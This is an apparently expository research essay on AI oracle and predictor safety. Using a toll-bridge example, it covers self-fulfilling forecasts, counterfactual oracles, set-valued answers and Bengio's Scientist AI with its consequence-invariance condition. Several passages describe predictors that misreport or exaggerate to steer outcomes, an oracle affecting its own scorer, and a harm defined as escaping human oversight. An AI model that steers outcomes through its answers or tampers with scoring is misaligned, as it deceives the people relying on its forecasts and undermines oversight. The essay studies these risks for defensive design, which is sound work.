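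Even without Q → A, the critic can still reduce its error by changing the toll. Suppose €2 always earns 1 point, while €8 earns 0 or 6 with equal probability. An accurate critic estimates 3 for the €8 toll, the actor charges it, and the critic's expected squared error is 9. If the critic estimated 0 for €8 instead, training would set the actor to €2 and the critic's error would be zero. This is the incentive described earlier for a predictor that can influence the planner's choice, except that here the influence passes through training.

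Both papers exclude this by assuming that each module's rule is the best response to the other's existing rule. A critic that takes the actor's rule as given cannot gain by misreporting. Jørgensen and colleagues also define *first mover rationality*, under which an agent assumes that the others will adapt to its choice. A critic that moves first would underrate the €8 toll. A diagram with several rounds of training would show the same influence as an ordinary path from one day's estimates to a later day's toll and score.

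The papers differ on whether there is an arrow from Ã to Q̃. The method in *Discovering Agents* includes the arrow because the critic is scored only on its estimate for the toll the actor charges, so the critic's best rule can depend on the actor's rule. The equations in the later paper omit it because they make the critic accurate about both tolls, whatever the actor does.

Because of this omission, the pair can settle on the worse toll. With the original rewards of 1 and 3, suppose the critic estimates 1 for the €2 toll and 0 for the €8 toll. The actor charges €2 and earns 1 point, and the critic's error is zero. Neither module can improve its score by changing alone, even though the €8 toll would earn 3 points. The proof therefore applies to pairs whose critic is also right about the actions the actor doesn't take. In practice, the actor usually has to try those actions now and then during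 training, as the city did on the third morning of the festival.

### What a robust policy reveals

If training can transfer the critic's knowledge to the actor, it is harder to claim that one module does all of a system's predicting. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, regardless of its design.

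The proof recovers the model by finding the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program decides each evening whether to buy insurance that costs €1,000 and pays €2,000 if the bridge jams. The purchase doesn't affect the traffic, and an optimal program buys when the chance of a jam is above 50%.

An experimenter forces a jam with probability α and otherwise puts roadworks near the bridge, and tells the program so. If x is the chance that roadworks cause a jam, the total chance is α + (1 − α)x. If the program starts buying at α = 0.2, then

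0.2 + 0.8x = 0.5, so x = 37.5%.

The experimenter can repeat this while keeping the roadworks away. If the program now starts buying at α = 4/9, the chance of a jam without roadworks is 10%. The experimenter can then infer from the program's purchases how much roadworks increase the risk, although the program never reported a probability.

For almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, similar experiments reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility. If the agent falls short of the best possible utility by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies that perform well under these changes.

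The theorem concerns the policy of the whole system. If a planner adapts by consulting the predictor each time, the recovered model may come entirely from the predictor. If the planner adapts just as well without the predictor, then the planner's own policy encodes a causal model. Levine stresses that the theorem does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. It therefore does not show which parameters, if any, contain the model. Levine adds that one cannot infer both the agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, so whoever recovers the model needs to know the goal.

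The result requires the agent to handle changes to every relevant variable and to have information about which change has occurred. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment, which is true of the insurance program but not of a planner that sets tolls. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such planners, but an actor that has only learned to charge €8 is far from robust enough for the result to apply.

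Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent pursues goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

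If a transition has a 50% probability, an optimal agent with goals of up to 201 steps determines that probability to within 5 percentage points, and an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often determines it to within 10. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action need not have learned a world model. A planner trained for one morning at a time could therefore contain much less predictive information than one trained over a year.

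In tests in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) then proved similar results for average performance, for policies that randomise, and for agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that tasks arranged in separate blocks favour agents that keep the corresponding information separate. This separation follows the structure of the tasks and need not match a designer's division between predicting and choosing.

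A designer who says that a planner contains no predictive knowledge can test this by disconnecting the predictor, telling the planner about changes such as roadworks or a broken barrier without retraining it, and measuring how well it still chooses. Good choices across many such changes would show that the planner has predictive information of its own, which would not be found by auditing the predictor alone.

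## Which scoring designs remove the predictor's reason to influence the world?

Withholding every forecast until its outcome is known removes the predictor's reason to influence the world, but it also makes the forecasts useless to the people who asked for them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore suggest hiding a small random share of the answers and scoring only those. They call this design a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions.

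### Scoring only the hidden answers

Suppose the city again charges everyone €4 and publishes the jam forecast for drivers. Each evening the forecaster commits to a forecast, and a computer then makes a random draw. Nineteen times out of twenty, the city publishes the forecast, and the penalty is zero whatever happens on the bridge. Otherwise the forecast goes to an automatic scorer, nobody ever sees it, and the scorer works out the Brier penalty from the morning's reading. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure event*. If E is 1 for an erasure and 0 for a published forecast, the loss is

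L = E × (F − M)².

Suppose also that drivers avoid predicted jams. When they have no forecast, the chance of a jam is 70%. When they read a forecast of p, it is

q = 0.4 − (p − 0.4)/3,

so a published forecast of 70% lowers the chance to 30%. The forecaster's expected loss is

0.05 × [0.7 × 0.3 + (p − 0.7)²],

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The drivers' reaction, q, does not appear in this formula, so the forecaster cannot lower its loss by provoking a particular reaction. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

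The draw has to come after the forecast, because a forecaster that could tell in advance which forecasts the city would publish would have no reason to make them accurate. Paul Christiano describes a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, in which any case may become training data and the decision comes only after the system has responded.

### Which arrows the design cuts

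With B standing for the drivers' plans, an ordinary published forecast affects its own score by the path F → B → T → M → L. In their paper on single-decision diagrams, Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each result of the draw:

- In *read mode*, people see the answer and the reward is always zero. This cuts the arrows into the reward, which at the bridge are F → L and M → L. The forecast still changes the traffic, but the traffic no longer affects the loss.
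- In *reward mode*, nobody sees the answer, which cuts F → B. The traffic affects the loss, but the forecast does not affect the traffic.

Neither diagram has a directed path from the forecast through the traffic to the loss, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the traffic. A single diagram covering both modes would contain all the arrows, plus a node for the draw, so the graphical test would admit the incentive. The incentive is still absent because F → B and M → L never operate on the same evening, which the arrows alone cannot show.

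In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues use a *twin network*, which places two versions of the same events side by side. At the bridge, both versions of the morning share the traffic history and the random terms, such as weather and breakdowns. In the actual morning, drivers read the forecast. In the counterfactual morning they read nothing, which leads to plans B′, traffic T′ and a reading M′. The loss compares the forecast with the counterfactual reading:

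F → L ← M′ ← T′ ← B′.

This design replaces the arrow M → L with M′ → L, where M′ is what would have happened if drivers had not read the forecast. Nothing that the forecast changes can then affect the loss. But no sensor can record M′ on a morning when drivers have read the forecast. Erasure events, in which the forecast is hidden from drivers, provide real examples of M′, whereas Holtman's version of the oracle has to infer M′ from other evidence.

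### Rare feedback and imperfect secrecy

Hiding one forecast in twenty gives the city about 18 scored mornings a year. To estimate a 70% jam rate with a standard error of five percentage points, it would need 84 scored mornings, or more than four and a half years. Hiding every other forecast would cut this to under six months, but drivers would have no forecast half the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke let one erasure cover many questions, with the scores added together, so the city could collect forecasts for every bridge and every hour on the same hidden evening. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, still consider the training slow and expensive.

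Erasure is also useless if it leaves the question without an answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. The toll planner has a similar problem. On evenings when the forecast is hidden, even from the planner, it has to charge some default toll, so the forecaster learns only about traffic at that toll.

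A hidden forecast must stay hidden from everyone who could act on it. If an employee tips off the drivers on one hidden evening in ten, the average chance of a jam on hidden mornings depends on the forecast again, with a tenth of the original strength. The scorer must also be automatic, because a human judge who reads the forecast could act on it.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends keeping the oracle's answer in protected storage until the outcome is known and then computing a simple distance between the two. The post originally said that this made tampering impossible. Its author withdrew the claim after Alex Turner objected that the scorer is still a physical system, which a capable enough oracle might find a way to affect.

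The information in a hidden answer can reach the public even if the answer itself stays secret. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to reword and ask again when the first answer is hidden. If the city publishes the second answer, drivers learn roughly what the hidden forecast would have told them. The scorer then grades the hidden forecast on a morning that a near-copy of it has influenced.

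### Several oracles and successive answers

For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the question to another oracle after an erasure. But somebody else may already have done so. Suppose a radio station runs its own counterfactual forecaster, with its own random draw, and drivers react to the broadcast just as they react to the city's forecast. When the city hides its forecast, the station still broadcasts one on 19 evenings out of 20. If both forecasters take this into account, they settle on the forecast p for which

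p = 0.95 × [0.4 − (p − 0.4)/3] + 0.05 × 0.7,

which is about 41%. The self-consistent forecast at this bridge is 40%, so hiding the answers has made almost no difference. A shared draw, which hid both forecasts on the same evenings, would bring the answer back to 70%.

Rubi and Johannes describe two AI companies that each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices, and conclude that only self-consistent predictions are stable for the pair. They also consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist. People in that world would have a strong reason to build another one and ask it the same question. The oracle could instead predict a world with no oracles at all, but that world would be very different from ours, and nobody knows how to train for it. A milder option is to predict a world in which a simple program with fixed answers has replaced the oracle.

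Successive answers from one forecaster can also interact. In an earlier example, Monday's warning of an 80% chance of a jam persuaded regular drivers to take the train from Tuesday, which made Tuesday easier to predict. Suppose the city hides one forecast in twenty and keeps the forecaster with the lowest total penalty over both days. An honest forecaster has an expected total of 0.025, compared with about 0.022 for one that exaggerates on Monday. Hiding forecasts reduces both days' penalties by almost the same proportion, so exaggerating still gives a lower expected total. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee requires each answer's reward to be independent of what happens in later episodes, both when forecasters are trained and when they are selected.

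### A correct answer about the wrong morning

Even if all of this works, when the forecaster publishes 70%, the bridge jams on only 30% of mornings. The forecaster has no incentive to influence traffic, and its forecast correctly gives the chance of a jam on a morning when nobody has read it. But a driver who reads it and stays home is avoiding a jam that probably won't happen. On published mornings, the forecast would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

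In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig's (2026) main objection to counterfactual questions is that anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads the answer" is false.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, scoring it only when its answer was hidden. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. (The self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5.)

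How much this matters depends on what the reader does with the answer. If an official uses the forecast only to decide how many tow trucks to keep ready, and drivers never see it, her reading it doesn't change the chance of a jam. The counterfactual answer also suits a city deciding whether to issue a warning, because it gives the risk of a jam if the city issues none, but it is a poor guide for drivers.

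Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The oracle still has an incentive to influence the outcome, but the list limits how much it can do so. Combining answers can undo this protection. Even if no five-bit message is dangerous, a ten-bit answer might be when two oracles each supply half of it.

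The low-bandwidth oracle works best when reading the answer does not change which answer is best. The bridge example does not meet this condition. If the list contains only "jam likely" and "jam unlikely", then "jam likely" is the best answer before anyone reads it, but drivers who take it as a 70% forecast make it wrong.

### Choosing among self-consistent answers

The alternative is to ask for a self-consistent answer, such as the 40% at this bridge. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that, for predictive models in general, finding a stable solution can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing an equilibrium of a game. Nobody knows an efficient general method for computing such equilibria.

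A question may also have several self-consistent answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident forecast brings in money and effort. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. The question provides no basis for choosing among them, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future on other grounds. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score cannot break the tie between those two. Any habit or preference that does would set the company's chance of success at 10% or 90%, and comparing the forecasts with the results would not reveal it.

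### Answering with a set

Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no choice. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak to determine the report. The answer "0% to 100%" always meets this requirement. In the founder's case, the single answers 10% and 90% also meet it, and because they don't overlap, there is no smallest acceptable set to choose.

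The stronger requirement takes account of readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "30% to 70%" may settle on 60% and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The empty set counts as a part of C, and f(∅) is the probability when the oracle declines to answer.

To find such a set, let Φ(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. Adding values to C can only add values to Φ(C), so by the Knaster-Tarski theorem there is a smallest set that Φ leaves unchanged, and this set is the oracle's answer. If reactions are continuous, the oracle can find it by starting from the empty set and applying Φ repeatedly, adding any values that the sequence approaches without reaching.

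At the bridge, suppose the city reports only intervals and drivers react to the midpoint. The calculation is then short:

1. With no forecast, the chance of a jam is 70%, so 70% is in the answer.
2. Reporting 70% produces a chance of 30%, so 30% is in the answer, along with everything between.
3. The midpoints of intervals within this range run from 30% to 70%, and drivers' reactions to them produce chances between 30% and about 43%. These are already in the answer, so the calculation stops.

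The forecaster reports "30% to 70%", and the actual chance is then about 37%. Heitzig proves that if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the interval runs from the event's probability when no forecast is given to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. The proof requires that the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to its individual values. Rounding the endpoints outwards to a fixed precision makes the search finish in a limited number of steps and never makes the interval too narrow.

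### What the set costs

The bridge has only one self-consistent forecast, 40%, but the set-valued answer is 40 points wide. Most of that width comes from the no-answer probability, which every acceptable set must contain. If drivers act on any part of the report, the chance can't rise above about 43%. The top of the interval applies only to a morning when nobody has a forecast, and Heitzig criticizes counterfactual answers for the same fault. The rule also finds an answer for the earlier Covid-19 forecaster whose every forecast was wrong, but as an interval that answer is "0% to 100%".

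The smallest set can also leave out self-consistent answers. In the founder's case, Heitzig assumes that she has a 40% chance of success if she receives no answer, and that wide ranges tend to unsettle her. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated values up to 40%. It omits 80% and 90% because repeated questioning that starts at 40% leads down to 10%. A variant that must include every self-consistent answer gives 10% to 90%, which represents the possibilities more fairly but tells the founder very little.

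The interval depends heavily on the starting point. If wide ranges did not unsettle the founder, a no-answer probability of 79% would lead to the interval "10% to 79%", while 81% would lead to "81% to 90%". The rule removes the oracle's choice among answers, but a small error in estimating the no-answer probability can change the answer just as that choice could.

Those estimates have to come from a predictor. Heitzig proposes training one to forecast the outcome of each possible report and using a separate search to apply the rule. The reports then play the same role as the tolls in conditional forecasting, so the predictor could again gain by misjudging untested reports and leading the search to an outcome that is easy to predict. Heitzig requires that no gradient pass back through the search, but like other stop-gradients, this does not prevent trial and error or selection from rewarding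 such misjudgements. He lists how to estimate reactions to reports that nobody has made as an open problem.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give a separate reason to expect uninformative answers when influence is strong. They study predictions that are sets of outcomes, where the set should contain the true outcome with, say, 90% probability once retraining has settled. If the influence has a strength of 1 or more, no method can guarantee this from finite data without sometimes giving the uninformative answer "jam or no jam".

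The proof compares a world where the chance of a jam is always slightly above the forecast with one where it is always slightly below. The two worlds produce almost identical records, but retraining ends in near-certain jams in the first and near-certain clear roads in the second. Below a strength of 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − a)², where a is the strength. That means 4 times as much data at 0.5 and 25 times as much at 0.8, the strength at the earlier bridge where drivers made forecasts come true.

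### Comparing the designs

Of these designs, only hiding answers at random both cuts the causal path through the traffic and lets the city check the forecasts on real mornings. It suits readers who want to know what would happen without a forecast. If readers need to know what will happen now that they have the answer, the design must keep the forecast's influence and control how the system selects an answer. Bengio and colleagues leave that selection to written, audited criteria outside the predictor, and Heitzig offers his rule as one such criterion.

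| Design | Arrow removed | What the answer means | What must hold in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding answers at random | F → B on scored mornings, F → L and M → L on the rest | The chance of a jam if nobody reads the forecast | Unpredictable draws, real secrecy, a secure scorer, and no other forecast on hidden evenings |
| Inferring the unread morning, as in Holtman's oracle | M → L, with M′ → L in its place | The chance of a jam if nobody reads the forecast | Good evidence about mornings without a forecast |
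| Short list of permitted answers | None | The best-scoring answer on the list, given how people react | Every answer is safe, alone and in combination |
| Zero-sum scoring | None, but the two penalties cancel | The chance of a jam at the toll charged | Predictors have the same information and do not coordinate |
| Set-valued answers | None, but a fixed rule picks the report | A range that stays correct however readers narrow it | Accurate estimates for every possible report, and no training or selection through the rule |

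## Can a predictor be trained so that the consequences of its answers never reach it?

A counterfactual oracle still learns from events that happen after it answers, so it depends on secrecy to keep its answers from influencing those events. A designer could instead score the predictor only on records that existed before training began. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design of this kind, the Scientist AI, which is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

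Suppose the city trains its forecaster on a log, D, that ends on the day training starts. If P stands for the forecaster's parameters, the diagram has these paths:

P → L ← D

P → F → B → T → M

The parameters affect the loss L directly. They also affect the drivers' plans B, the traffic T and the sensor reading M through the published forecast F. But no arrow leads from B, T or M to L, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on these three variables.

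Any program that the city trains once and then freezes has this diagram, but it may still steer if it generalises badly from the old records or if developers choose among checkpoints by their live results. Bengio and colleagues also worry that programs that learn to imitate human text may pick up the goals of the people who wrote it.

### Facts and claims

The Scientist AI's training data consist of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The sensor read 'jam' at 8:10 on 3 March" is a factual observation. "A councillor said on 3 March that the new toll works" is a communication act, and it is true even if the toll is useless. Most ordinary text is recorded as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting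 *epistemic contextualisation*, and they specify what it must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

Whether the toll works is a *latent variable*, something the records bear on but never settle. The predictor has to estimate its probability, using Bayes' rule as the standard. Suppose jams occur on 20% of mornings if the toll works and 60% if it doesn't, and that both possibilities start out equally likely. The log covers two mornings, one with a jam and one without. The probability of that record is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the toll works and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if it doesn't, so the toll works with probability 0.16/0.40 = 40%. The chance of a jam tomorrow is then

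0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 44%.

If councillors are twice as likely to say that a toll works when it does as when it doesn't, the councillor's statement raises the probability that the toll works to 57% and lowers the chance of a jam to 37%. The statement is evidence only to the extent that the councillor would be more likely to make it if it were true.

The starting probabilities are the *prior*, P₀, and the updated ones are the *posterior*, Pₙ. For a question y in a context x, with a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records,

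Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor, Q, is a neural network that learns to approximate Pₙ. Its training loss must be zero when Q equals the exact posterior and positive otherwise. The prior and the records are fixed before training begins, so nothing that happens afterward can change the posterior that Q is trained to match.

The full calculation is too large to carry out for a realistic set of statements, so a second program, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant latent statements, such as "the toll works". The predictor gives each a probability and averages over them, as in the 44% calculation. When a record contains a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. This is meant to keep "X is true" separate from "people say X", even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

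Bengio and colleagues do not start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people. They suggest that fine-tuning such a model on contextualised data could still provide some evidence about the approach.

### Publishing an answer

The predictor must also be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention. At the bridge where drivers avoid predicted jams, the chance of a jam is 70% without a forecast, and 0.4 − (p − 0.4)/3 after a forecast of p. An accurate predictor would therefore answer three different questions as follows:

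- What is the chance of a jam if the city publishes nothing? 70%.
- What is it under do(publish 70%)? 30%.
- What is it under do(publish 40%)? 40%.

The do() matters because observing that the city had published 70% would be evidence of heavy traffic in the log, whereas setting the number by intervention is not. In training, no learning signal may pass back through the published answer; other designs use a stop-gradient to ensure this.

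An outer program called the *Scaffold* decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(jam | do(publish q)),

which here gives 40%. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses among them by written, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. If none does, it can publish the number that comes closest.

These steps rely on the predictor to judge forecasts that the city has never published. *The Scientist AI*, an earlier LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

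Before the Scaffold publishes anything, it runs a harm check called the *Guardrail*. The predictor estimates the probability of a harm chosen by the designers, once assuming that the Scaffold releases the answer and once assuming that it doesn't. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would succeed. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

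The Guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, an invented figure, the rise would be

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 3.75.

The Scaffold withholds any answer for which the rise reaches a threshold α. The consequences of an answer therefore influence whether the system publishes it, through a rule that people can read and change, but they never influence the predictor's training.

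### Relabelling the future

Informally, Bengio and colleagues state this last condition as a rule that the training code must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. They formalise it as *consequence-invariance*, which uses relabellings of the future.

Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether the bridge's left or right lane closes for repairs, and that the lanes are identical. Take every possible history of the world and swap "left" with "right" from tomorrow on. The past stays the same, and each history has the same prior probability as the one that replaces it. Let σ be any relabelling with these two properties, and let σy be the statement y after relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

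Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The predictor must therefore give "the left lane closes" and "the right lane closes" the same probability, because nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes the two futures.

The exact posterior always passes this test. Because the dataset lies in the past, relabelling leaves it unchanged, so

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ)

= P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ)

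= Pₙ(y | x).

The middle step holds because σ preserves prior probabilities.

The definition also determines the forecast in one of the earlier bridge examples. In that example, publishing a jam probability of p made the true probability 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), and forecasts of 0 and 100% had the best expected score. The formula stays the same if we swap "jam" with "clear" and every forecast p with 1 − p. If the prior also treats p and 1 − p alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must give a jam and a clear road a probability of 50% each.

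But this depends on the symmetry. When the self-consistent forecast was 70% and the strength of the influence was 0.25, the best-scoring forecast was 80%. Swapping jams with clear roads changes the probabilities in that case, so this relabelling does not rule out the exaggerated forecast. Consequence-invariance forbids preferences between otherwise equivalent futures, but many of the preferences a designer might worry about are between futures that differ in other ways.

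Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a program that answers 50% to every question is perfectly invariant. A half-trained network would not be invariant, because its errors would be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the training process. The loss must be the same for Q and its relabelled version, σQ, and an update from one predictor to another must be as likely as the corresponding update between their relabelled versions.

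They argue that any loss that rewards outcomes breaks this condition. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and the loss favours one because its answers make event E₁ more likely than E₂, an otherwise equally probable event. Swapping E₁ and E₂ would reverse the ranking, but an invariant loss must rank the predictors the same way before and after the swap. The argument covers a standard class of rewards, and the exact relationship between the informal and formal conditions remains open.

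### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes the probability of a step to the right. If the published probability is between 25% and 75%, the marker then moves right with exactly that probability.

Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy doesn't limit where the predictor can send the marker. A predictor could steer it toward +3 without making a wrong forecast by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +3 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

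The relevant relabelling is a mirror image. It swaps left with right, position z with −z, and each published forecast p with 1 − p. Consequence-invariance then requires

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The forecasts at +2 and −2 must add up to 100%, and the forecast at 0 must be 50%.

| Position | Forecast when steering towards +3 | Forecast when steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 75% |
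| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| +2 | 75% | 25% |

Steering towards +3 fails because the forecasts at −2 and +2 add up to 150%. Steering towards 0 passes because the centre is its own mirror image, so a pull towards it is the same after relabelling. A predictor would also pass if it pulled the marker towards +3 from the right half of the line and towards −3 from the left half, since the two pulls are mirror images.

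More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version, the positions form a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. The relabellings now include every rotation of the ring, so an invariant predictor has to make the same forecast at every position and cannot steer towards any of them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful symmetries a real deployment has, or how many of them the predictor's language can express, though they call this question critical.

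The example also shows that the design leaves the Scaffold considerable discretion. In the random walk, any forecast from 25% to 75% is self-consistent, so the Scaffold's criteria for choosing among these forecasts could determine where the marker goes. Heitzig's set-valued answers are meant to remove this discretion, which he considers a plausible way for hidden goals to develop.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

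Real training never reaches the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to stop at a dangerous predictor. They fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if its answers, after the Guardrail filters them, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a chosen amount, A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities come from the exact posterior, so "dangerous" depends on what the data support, which may differ from the truth.

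The next step is to group predictors into *loss bands*, so that all the predictors in a band have nearly the same training loss. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band among randomly initialised networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

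Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Loss band | Dangerous share of random networks | Share of trained networks in this band |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Middle | 4 in a million | 9% |
| Low | 2 in a million | 90% |

R_shell is 4 in a million. If training multiplies the dangerous share in a band by at most 50, the bound is 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. The true probability would be lower, because most trained networks are in a band with fewer dangerous ones. Even if training multiplied the share by the full 50 in every band, the probability would be

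0.01 × 50 + 0.09 × 200 + 0.90 × 100 = 108.5 in a million.

The proof takes this same weighted average but uses the largest share and the largest factor for every band. It uses bands because training is supposed to move networks from high loss to low loss, and only an increase in danger among equally accurate networks counts towards C_bad. The theorem is useful only if both quantities are small. If C_bad were 250,000, for example, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would be useless.

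### Are the two quantities small?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require it to pass 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

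They also give a geometric version, which treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with d dimensions, only m of which matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions contain m/d of the arrow's squared length. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, that is 1%. If the errors are dangerous only when this share reaches 10%, then by their formula the probability of danger is below 10⁻³¹.

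Both estimates, unlike the theorem itself, assume that errors are spread roughly at random. Neural networks use the same parameters for many questions, so their errors tend to come in groups. If 1% of predictors held the mistaken belief that flattery is harmless, and that belief produced all 10,000 of the chatbot errors, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric estimate can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. They expect paraphrases, contradictions and related evidence to expose a systematic misunderstanding, which is plausible for common subjects but less so for rare ones.

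The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training. If the loss never depends on the harm, training can favour dangerous predictors only when danger happens to correlate with something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size. Researchers could check whether such properties predict which networks in a band are dangerous.

The results have this status:

| Claim | Status |
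|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| Confident errors become rare as training continues | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior |
| The predictor converges to the posterior | Assumed |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning in the predictor | Assumed, with informal arguments |
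| The Guardrail limits total harm when the predictor is exact | Assumed |
| The prior and the data are not slanted towards some outcome | Assumed |

The assumption about total harm is needed because the Guardrail checks one answer at a time. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the rises added up, the odds would be 2.7 times as high, even though every answer would pass a check with a threshold of 0.2.

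LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor.

### Objections and replies

Consequence-invariance is hard to test from the outside. To show a violation, a tester must find a relabelling that moves the relevant events, and real situations rarely have symmetries as neat as the random walk's. Bengio and colleagues accept this and hope to build a loss that has the property by construction. One proposal separates the loss for explaining the past from the loss for predicting the future, with a stop-gradient so that future predictions cannot alter beliefs about the past. They have not yet shown that this meets the formal condition. In practice, an auditor could much more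 easily check whether the training code uses any live results.

The safety bound is hard to test for a similar reason. Finding many dangerous predictors in one loss band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The low-loss bands matter most, and they are the hardest to sample because random networks almost never have a low loss.

The definition also depends on the prior, which is a more philosophical difficulty. The mirror image in the random walk works only because the prior treats a published forecast of p and one of 1 − p as equally likely. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer the marker to +3, those forecasts would be the exact posterior and would count as consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues point out that any definition the posterior always satisfies must be sensitive to the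 prior in this way. They ask for a broad prior that favours simple explanations, and leave deliberately slanted priors and datasets out of their analysis. That is reasonable for a first theorem, but it means that a predictor is "disinterested" only relative to a prior that somebody chose.

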